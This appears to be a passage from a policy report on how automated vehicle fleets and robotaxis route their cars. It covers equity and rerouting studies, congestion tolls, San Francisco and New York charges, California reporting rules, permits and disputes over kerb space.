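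An operator can also make equality the objective itself. Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Routing Guidance for Emerging Transportation Systems with Improved Dynamic Trip Equity*, score each trip on time (40%), cost (40%) and convenience (20%), relative to the best any kind of vehicle could offer. At each junction, the software picks the route that most nearly equalises the scores of travellers competing for the same roads. Hu and colleagues' rerouting rule does something similar within a single fleet.

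The test used a simplified map of Boston with 500 private cars, 300 automated cars and 200 ride-hailing cars carrying two travellers each. The equity score, which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the trip scores, was 0.818, up from 0.734 with routes planned before departure. The average trip was much shorter for all three kinds of vehicle, because the software also reacted to congestion.

Compared with software that reacts to congestion but ignores equity, which is the fairer comparison, automated and ride-hailing cars had trips 14.7% and 8.8% shorter, while trips in private cars took 3.1 minutes longer. Bai and colleagues defend this by arguing that private car owners tend to be richer, but their simulation does not give travellers incomes. A city using this method to protect human drivers from an automated fleet would instead make their trips longer. An assessor should therefore ask for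 each group's travel time in minutes as well as the score.

### Rerouting only when it helps

All these remedies choose routes for ordinary trips. When something blocks the road, the operator also has to decide how many cars to divert. In *Predictive Rerouting of Connected and Automated Vehicles Using Traffic and Charging Demand*, Kinchen, Bai and Malikopoulos (2026) simulated crashes and blocked junctions in part of New York City, with about 570 vehicles in each run. Between 5% and 45% of them could change route. A neural network predicted congestion and charging demand about two minutes ahead, and a car switched only if the new route had a better combined score for congestion, CO2, length and charging demand.

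Over five runs, the software made 41 route changes, and a measure of congestion fell by 1.8% compared with no rerouting. Two simpler methods made 146 and 153 changes but, by the published figures, reduced it by less than 0.5%. Rerouting more cars evidently moved much of the congestion onto other roads.

But cars drove less and emitted less CO2 without rerouting. The congestion measure compares each car's time on a road segment with the time it would have taken there on its original route with no other cars on the road. Segments that a car used only because of a detour have no such baseline, and Kinchen and colleagues left them out, so the 1.8% excludes much of the time spent on detours. Each result also comes from a single run. These results are reasonable evidence for rerouting sparingly, but weak evidence that rerouting saves time overall.

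### Why operators and passengers might refuse

An operator has little reason to adopt most of this voluntarily. On the river crossing, 100 social cars save the 900 human drivers about 14 hours in total compared with 100 selfish ones, worth about $128 at $9 an hour. But the fleet's passengers lose six hours, worth $54, and the cars drive 704 km farther, costing another $176 at $0.25 per km. These losses total $230, so an operator would reject the change even if it could collect the full $128 from the human drivers.

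If route B were only 5 km long, the extra driving would cost $22, and the deal would be worthwhile. Social routing therefore makes the most sense where the alternative is slower but not much longer. Even then, the operator cannot charge 900 other drivers, so the city would have to arrange the payment, for instance through a toll.

Passengers may object even if the operator agrees. A robotaxi passenger who doesn't like a slow route can use another company, and someone who owns an automated car might drive it themselves. The best evidence comes from human drivers whose apps asked them to make a detour for other people's benefit. *Achieving social routing via navigation apps* (Vosough and Roncoli, 2024) cites a survey in which 80% of people said they would accept a detour that added 10% to their trip. The share fell steadily as the detour grew, and sharply beyond 30%. At the system optimum on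 the river crossing, B is 55% slower than A, so many passengers would probably refuse B. A 25% limit would keep detours within the range most people say they would accept.

Vosough and Roncoli compared surveys with real choices in Amsterdam and Helsinki and found significant differences between what people said they would do and what they did. They also describe an American study of real choices in which drivers were almost as likely to follow advice to switch routes when the difference in time was large (39%) as when it was small (about 42%). *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands, practical trial with in-car travel* reports that, in a trial with about 20,000 participants, half followed advice they received on the road that was meant to spread traffic over several roads. The evaluators considered 50% high.

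Whether passengers accept a slower route depends partly on how the operator asks. Vosough and Roncoli asked survey respondents to imagine a 20-minute trip and say whether they would accept up to two, five or eight extra minutes to keep traffic out of residential areas, make school zones safer or cut emissions. For all three goals, people accepted longer detours when they got something in return. An operator could therefore offer the slow road at a lower fare and let passengers choose, and would also learn how much they value their time. Hoffmann and colleagues expect people to accept rotation if the operator shows them how much time they have saved, though they say this needs a separate study.

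An operator or city that relies on voluntary cooperation should plan for refusals. In *A Cooperative Compliance Control Framework for Socially Optimal Mixed Traffic Routing* (2025), a central planner monitors which drivers ignore its advice and adjusts the other drivers' routes. If half of the 158 drivers that the system optimum moves from A to B refuse, 676 cars stay on A and the average trip takes 15.2 minutes. This still achieves about three-quarters of the possible time saving, because the first cars to leave a crowded road reduce its congestion the most.

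## Charges, limits and reporting rules for fleets

Few operators or passengers will choose a slow road to benefit others, but a public authority can charge more for the fast one, attach conditions to permits and require operators to report what their cars do. The tolls for the river crossing are calculated, while the evidence on existing charges comes from tax rules and the first year of New York's congestion toll. That evidence mostly concerns taxis and ride-hailing, and doesn't show how a charge would change an automated fleet's routes.

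### A toll for the river crossing

At the system optimum, one more car on route A delays other drivers by a combined 14.3 minutes, and one more car on route B delays them by 7.6. Route A should therefore carry a toll worth the difference, 6.7 minutes. The trip takes 12.1 minutes on A and 18.8 on B, so the toll makes the two routes equally attractive and no driver gains by switching. If an hour is worth $9, the toll is $1.00.

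The toll leaves drivers worse off unless the city returns the revenue. Without a toll, every crossing took 16.4 minutes, so each driver now loses the equivalent of 2.4 minutes, or $0.36. The city collects $597. If it divides that equally among the 1,000 drivers, each receives $0.60 and is $0.24 better off than without the toll.

A flat toll also sorts drivers by income. Someone who values an hour at $40 pays the $1 toll to save time worth about $4.50, while someone who values an hour at $6 would save time worth only $0.67 and takes the slow road.

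A large fleet should pay less per car than an individual driver, because its operator already accounts for the delay its cars cause one another. If the fleet makes up a fifth of the traffic on both roads, a toll of $0.80 is enough to make a selfish operator route its cars optimally. The right toll also depends on how drivers choose routes. If they follow the logit formula with β = 5, some take B anyway, and about $0.70 produces the same split. A city should therefore start with a low toll, count cars, and adjust the toll.

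The toll's one serious side effect is that it sends 158 more cars over the 12 km road, which adds 1,263 km of driving. A carbon price, assumed here to be $100 a tonne, would bring only about three of those cars back to route A. The 8 extra kilometres emit about 0.55 kg of CO2 in a petrol car, which would cost the driver 5.5 cents, the equivalent of 22 seconds of their time.

A charge per kilometre can be higher because it can also cover tyre dust, noise and crash risk. The table shows the best combination of charges at several prices per kilometre, assuming drivers consider only time and charges.

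| Charge per km | Congestion charge on A | Total paid on A | Total paid on B | Cars on A | Average time (min) | VKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0 | 597 | 14.8 | 7,220 |
| $0.075 | $1.40 | $1.70 | $0.90 | 629 | 14.9 | 6,970 |
| $0.15 | $1.80 | $2.40 | $1.80 | 660 | 15.1 | 6,720 |
| $0.375 | $3.00 | $4.50 | $4.50 | 755 | 16.4 | 5,960 |

In the last row the charge is the same on both roads, so drivers split between them as they would with no charges. A city that values the harm from each kilometre driven at 37.5 cents or more has no reason to move drivers to the long road.

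An operator may also pay the toll and keep the same route. If running a car costs $0.25 per km, route B costs $2 more than route A, not counting time, so a $1 toll on route A won't change the operator's choice. The city would raise some money, but traffic would stay the same.

### Congestion, distance, empty distance and occupancy

Because a toll on one road changes only some of the harm, cities have considered charging for other things as well.

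| Charge on | What it changes | How a city measures it | How an operator could avoid it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congested roads or zones | Routes and times of travel | Cameras or toll tags | Waiting just outside the zone | Passengers, if the operator adds it to the fare |
| All distance | Detours and the number of trips | Odometers or GPS records | Keeping idle cars beyond the city limits | The operator, then passengers |
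| Empty distance | Waiting, repositioning and drives to pickups | Operators' logs of when a passenger is aboard | Recording empty trips as tests or staff rides | The operator, then passengers |
| Single occupancy | Whether strangers share | Bookings or seat sensors | Selling "shared" rides that rarely find a second passenger | People who ride alone |

A charge on empty distance most closely matches the problem in the operating records. At $0.10 per empty kilometre, Waymo would have paid about $0.44 per ride in California from April to June 2026 and about $0.63 from July to September, when its cars drove more empty kilometres per ride. An operator could reduce the charge by improving its dispatching, but also by leaving cars at the kerb, so the charge needs an accompanying parking policy. A single-occupancy charge must treat empty cars as the worst case, or they will escape it.

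### What San Francisco and New York charge

San Francisco has taxed ride-hailing fares since January 2020, and the tax covers driverless rides. The city wrote the law expecting autonomous vehicles to add to congestion, according to the ordinance's findings as published by American Legal Publishing. Companies pay 3.25% of the fare for an ordinary ride and 1.5% for one the passenger asked to share, according to the San Francisco Treasurer's *Traffic Congestion Mitigation Tax (TCM)*. Electric cars qualified for the lower rate until the end of 2024, so the tax on an ordinary Waymo ride more than doubled in January 2025. The city controller estimated that the tax would raise $30 to $35 million a year, half for public transport and half for safer streets.

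The tax on a $20 fare is $0.65, no matter how far the car drove empty to reach the passenger. Waymo bases its fare on the most direct route, so detours add no tax. The shared rate applies even if the car never picks up a second passenger. Rides that start outside the city are not taxed. For rides that leave the city, a company may exempt half the fare if it does so for every such ride. Subscription fees count as part of the fare, which closes one gap in the rules.

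The city can't fix this by raising the rates, because state law, as published by FindLaw, caps them at their present level. With an elasticity of −0.6, a 3.25% price rise would cut rides by no more than 2%. The tax therefore raises modest revenue and does little to limit driving.

New York charges most private cars $9 a day to enter Manhattan at or below 60th Street. The MTA, the transport authority that runs the scheme, explains in *Taxis and For-Hire Vehicles* that passengers of enrolled companies pay per trip instead. The charge is $1.50 in an Uber or Lyft and $0.75 in a taxi. Six Uber trips therefore raise as much as one private car's daily toll.

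Before the toll began, Bruce Schaller, a former city transport official, warned that low fees would move people from their own cars and public transport into taxis. In Streetsblog USA (2023), he proposed a fee of about 40% of the car toll, which would be $3.60 at today's rate.

CiTTi Magazine reports that traffic in the zone fell by 11% in the first year and that the scheme raised more than $550 million. Chauffeur Driven, a trade magazine that summarised MTA's evaluation, says 3% fewer ride-hailing vehicles and 7% more yellow taxis operated in the zone, and their combined trips rose by about 1.4%. MTA attributes most of this to trends that predate the toll, and The Transportation Alliance, an industry body, interprets the evaluation as showing no effect on either business. But if taxi and ride-hailing trips rose while total traffic fell, their share of traffic probably grew, a mild version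 of what Schaller feared. Comparing one year with the next also can't show what would have happened without the charge.

A writer whose traffic model state officials used for the 2019 law had forecast that congestion pricing would raise at least $60 million a month in net revenue, but it has struggled to reach $50 million, according to Vital City's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In*.

Taxi and ride-hailing passengers supplied about 27% of the revenue. Under the same rules, a robotaxi would pay for each passenger trip but nothing for driving empty in the zone, so critics want a different charge for robotaxis. A July 2026 report by Open Plans and Hunter College researchers, covered in Streetsblog NYC (2026), recommends exploring distance-based fees. It found that Waymo's cars in California drive 0.71 miles empty for every mile with a passenger, compared with 0.49 for Uber and Lyft in New York.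 A robotaxi therefore drives 14.8% farther in total per passenger mile. With Waymo's figures for July to September, the gap would be nearly 29%.

### What California makes operators report

A charge on distance or empty driving depends on records that the operator keeps, so it needs reporting rules. CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) sets California's current ones. Operators with paying passengers must report every trip, including requests they didn't fulfil, with its time, mileage, vehicle and census tracts. Companies still in the unpaid pilot phase must do the same once they exceed 300 trips in a quarter.

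Since 2025 they must also report each time a car gets stuck for two minutes or longer and can't continue without help, including whether it blocked a traffic lane, a bus or an emergency vehicle. Stuck cars affect travel times as well as safety because they delay everyone behind them.

CPUC staff proposed that operators report some data monthly. San Francisco supported this, but the operators objected to the work involved. The commission kept the reports quarterly, due a month after each quarter ends. Two industry parties also argued that collecting the data went beyond passenger safety and encroached on other regulators' authority. The commission rejected this argument and concluded that trip data would help the state evaluate effects on congestion and air pollution.

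Much of the reported data is still hidden from the public. Waymo has claimed confidentiality for parts of its paid-service reports since the first reports in 2022. CPUC still listed those claims as under review in April 2024, and in its November 2024 decision it postponed ruling on them until operators had also filed complete claims for the new categories. Platform Aeronaut warns that operators may still redact vehicle numbers, trip details or whole tables in the 2026 filings. San Francisco had asked the commission to decide in advance which fields were public.

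The table compares what an assessor needs with the data that CPUC's decisions and guidance describe.

| What an assessor needs | What operators report | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Distance with and without passengers | Miles in each phase of service | Monthly totals |
| Detours | Trip miles and the census tracts involved | Little, because Waymo blacks out much of it |
| Trip times by district or income | Times and census tracts, which an assessor can match to income data | Little |
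| Streets the cars use | Not listed | Nothing |
| What the software minimises | Not listed | Nothing |
| Delay to other drivers | Not listed | Whatever the city measures itself |

The missing fields may be easier to get than they look, because the 2024 decision lets CPUC staff add fields to the reporting templates without a new ruling. The commission also opened a successor proceeding in 2025, and said in the opening order that many issues about driverless passenger service remain unresolved. Exact routes could reveal where passengers live, so a better request would be the hourly number of fleet cars on each street, excluding streets with very few trips.

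Total mileage is also hard to find. Operators report test driving to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) but don't have to report their commercial mileage there, according to the *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, a proposal from San Francisco's county transport authority (SFCTA). The test mileage reported to the DMV fell from 9.1 million miles in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, probably because Waymo was moving its cars from testing to paid service, so the drop is not good evidence that driverless traffic fell.

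### Permits as a limit on fleets

In California, the DMV decides whether a company may run driverless cars, and the CPUC decides whether they may carry passengers. Cities have no say in either decision. In August 2026 the CPUC approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area and other parts of the state, a year after the DMV had (Maxwell 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). The DMV also imposed the freeway ban in November (Kelety 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban shows that a permit condition can change the routes of a whole fleet at once.

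SFCTA proposes permits in five stages, from testing with a safety driver to unrestricted service. Each stage limits where, when and with how many cars a company may operate, and the company advances by meeting performance benchmarks. These cover collisions, stuck cars and interference with emergency crews, but not traffic. A regulator could add a traffic benchmark, such as a limit on empty miles per ride that a company must meet before expanding its fleet. The share of miles driven empty would be a poorer benchmark, because longer passenger trips lower it even when empty miles stay the same.

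In October 2026 the Minneapolis city council voted 7 to 6 to require a human monitor in every driverless ride-hailing car. The mayor vetoed the plan the next day, and the veto stood. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026) reports that the mayor had criticised the plan before the vote. Mill City Hall's *Waymo, Big Tech and Democracy* (2026), the web page for an episode of a local politics podcast, describes the aim as protecting immigrant drivers. It also quotes an objection that the sponsors wouldn't wait for a full research report. A paid monitor would also make empty driving much more expensive, but it would remove most of a robotaxi's cost advantage.

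### The dispute over kerb space

Operators, city agencies and critics all say they want fewer empty miles, but disagree about who should give up kerb space to achieve that, and at what price.

Waymo wants cities to write permitting standards that let its cars wait at the kerb between rides. Arielle Fleisher points out in Streetsblog USA (2026) that taxis have stands and that ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco park for an average of ten minutes between trips. She argues that one waiting space could bring local businesses eight to ten times as many potential customer visits as a space for private cars.

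Chris Kucera replies in Streetsblog SF that a robotaxi waiting outside a shop might not drop anyone off there. He asks whether Waymo expects to pay for the spaces and whether residents could use them too. He wants a price on the space and wants cities to have power over fleet size, but he doesn't oppose waiting cars as such.

An opinion article in Streetsblog NYC (2026) argues that without dedicated space, robotaxis in New York would either cruise endlessly or double-park. Open Plans and the Hunter College researchers expect the same. In California, robotaxis spend about 58% of their empty time parked. The researchers estimate that if robotaxis in New York could park for only 25% of their empty time, a fleet of the size they studied would drive roughly 62,000 more miles a day. Waymo agrees that parking is a problem in New York and offers to share its experience with the city.

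City agencies have taken different approaches. SFCTA has focused on permits and data, while Los Angeles got Waymo to agree to stop its cars waiting in one neighbourhood. According to Fleisher, New York created an Office of Curb Management this year and is considering meters, residential permits and prices that change with demand.

Neither side's evidence is independent. Waymo asked for the simulation of a ban on kerbside waiting and, according to Kucera, paid for it. Open Plans campaigns for less car traffic and shares a parent company with Streetsblog, which published both sides of the argument.

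Kucera's proposal to charge for waiting works only if waiting costs less than circling. A car that circles at 15 km/h and costs $0.25 per km to run costs its operator $3.75 an hour, so a higher kerb fee would send it back into traffic. If an electric robotaxi costs only $0.10 per km, the limit drops to $1.50 an hour, which may be less than parking on a busy street is worth. To charge more than that, a city would also have to charge for empty driving. A charge of $0.10 per empty kilometre would raise the limit to $3 an hour.

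### Whether to act while fleets are small

Waymo's spokesman told Streetsblog NYC that the company has about 3,500 cars nationwide, while New York City has more than 100,000 for-hire drivers. At that scale, a fleet's routing can't do much damage. *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026), an opinion article from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticises the state's notoriously slow and bureaucratic permitting. Early rules might also suit the wrong kind of service. In a paper for the Eno Center for Transportation, Truslow and Higgins expect robotaxis and human drivers to share the roads for the foreseeable future, and argue that the effects will depend on how companies organise their services. Lyft, which has an interest in networks that combine the two, funded the work.

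The most detailed comparison of policies comes from Australia. Davies, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Impacts of Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, set out six scenarios for 2050, combining three levels of regulation with high or low uptake:

- With little regulation, owners may use automated cars freely and send them out empty, and shared cars compete with public transport.
- With moderate regulation, private use is still free, but shared cars must complement public transport and there are limits on empty running.
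- With strict regulation, private use is controlled too, and a shared car couldn't, for example, carry someone between two stations on the same railway line.

Davies and colleagues judge that strict regulation would be best for the environment and unregulated mass use worst. They expect few effects below 25% uptake and full effects only above 50%. Most of the experts they surveyed thought uptake would reach at most 40% by 2050. They still recommend setting rules early, so that governments can shape how people use the cars before habits form.

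Their scenarios rest on a literature review and expert opinion, with no traffic simulation, and were funded by a government-backed research programme. Davies and colleagues say the gains from smoother driving and better routing depend on high uptake, but they set no such threshold for empty driving, which begins with the first car. A selfish fleet on the river crossing harms human drivers only when its share is small, so low uptake doesn't protect them either.

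The case for waiting is therefore strongest for rules that are hard to undo, such as fleet caps and dedicated kerb space. It is weakest for reporting, because cities cannot reconstruct 2026 traffic later if they don't collect the data now, and a company with 50 cars can file the same spreadsheet as one with 5,000. A charge per kilometre falls in between. A small fleet would pay almost nothing, and the charge would grow with the distance its cars drive, so a city could adopt a low rate now without guessing how large the fleet will become.
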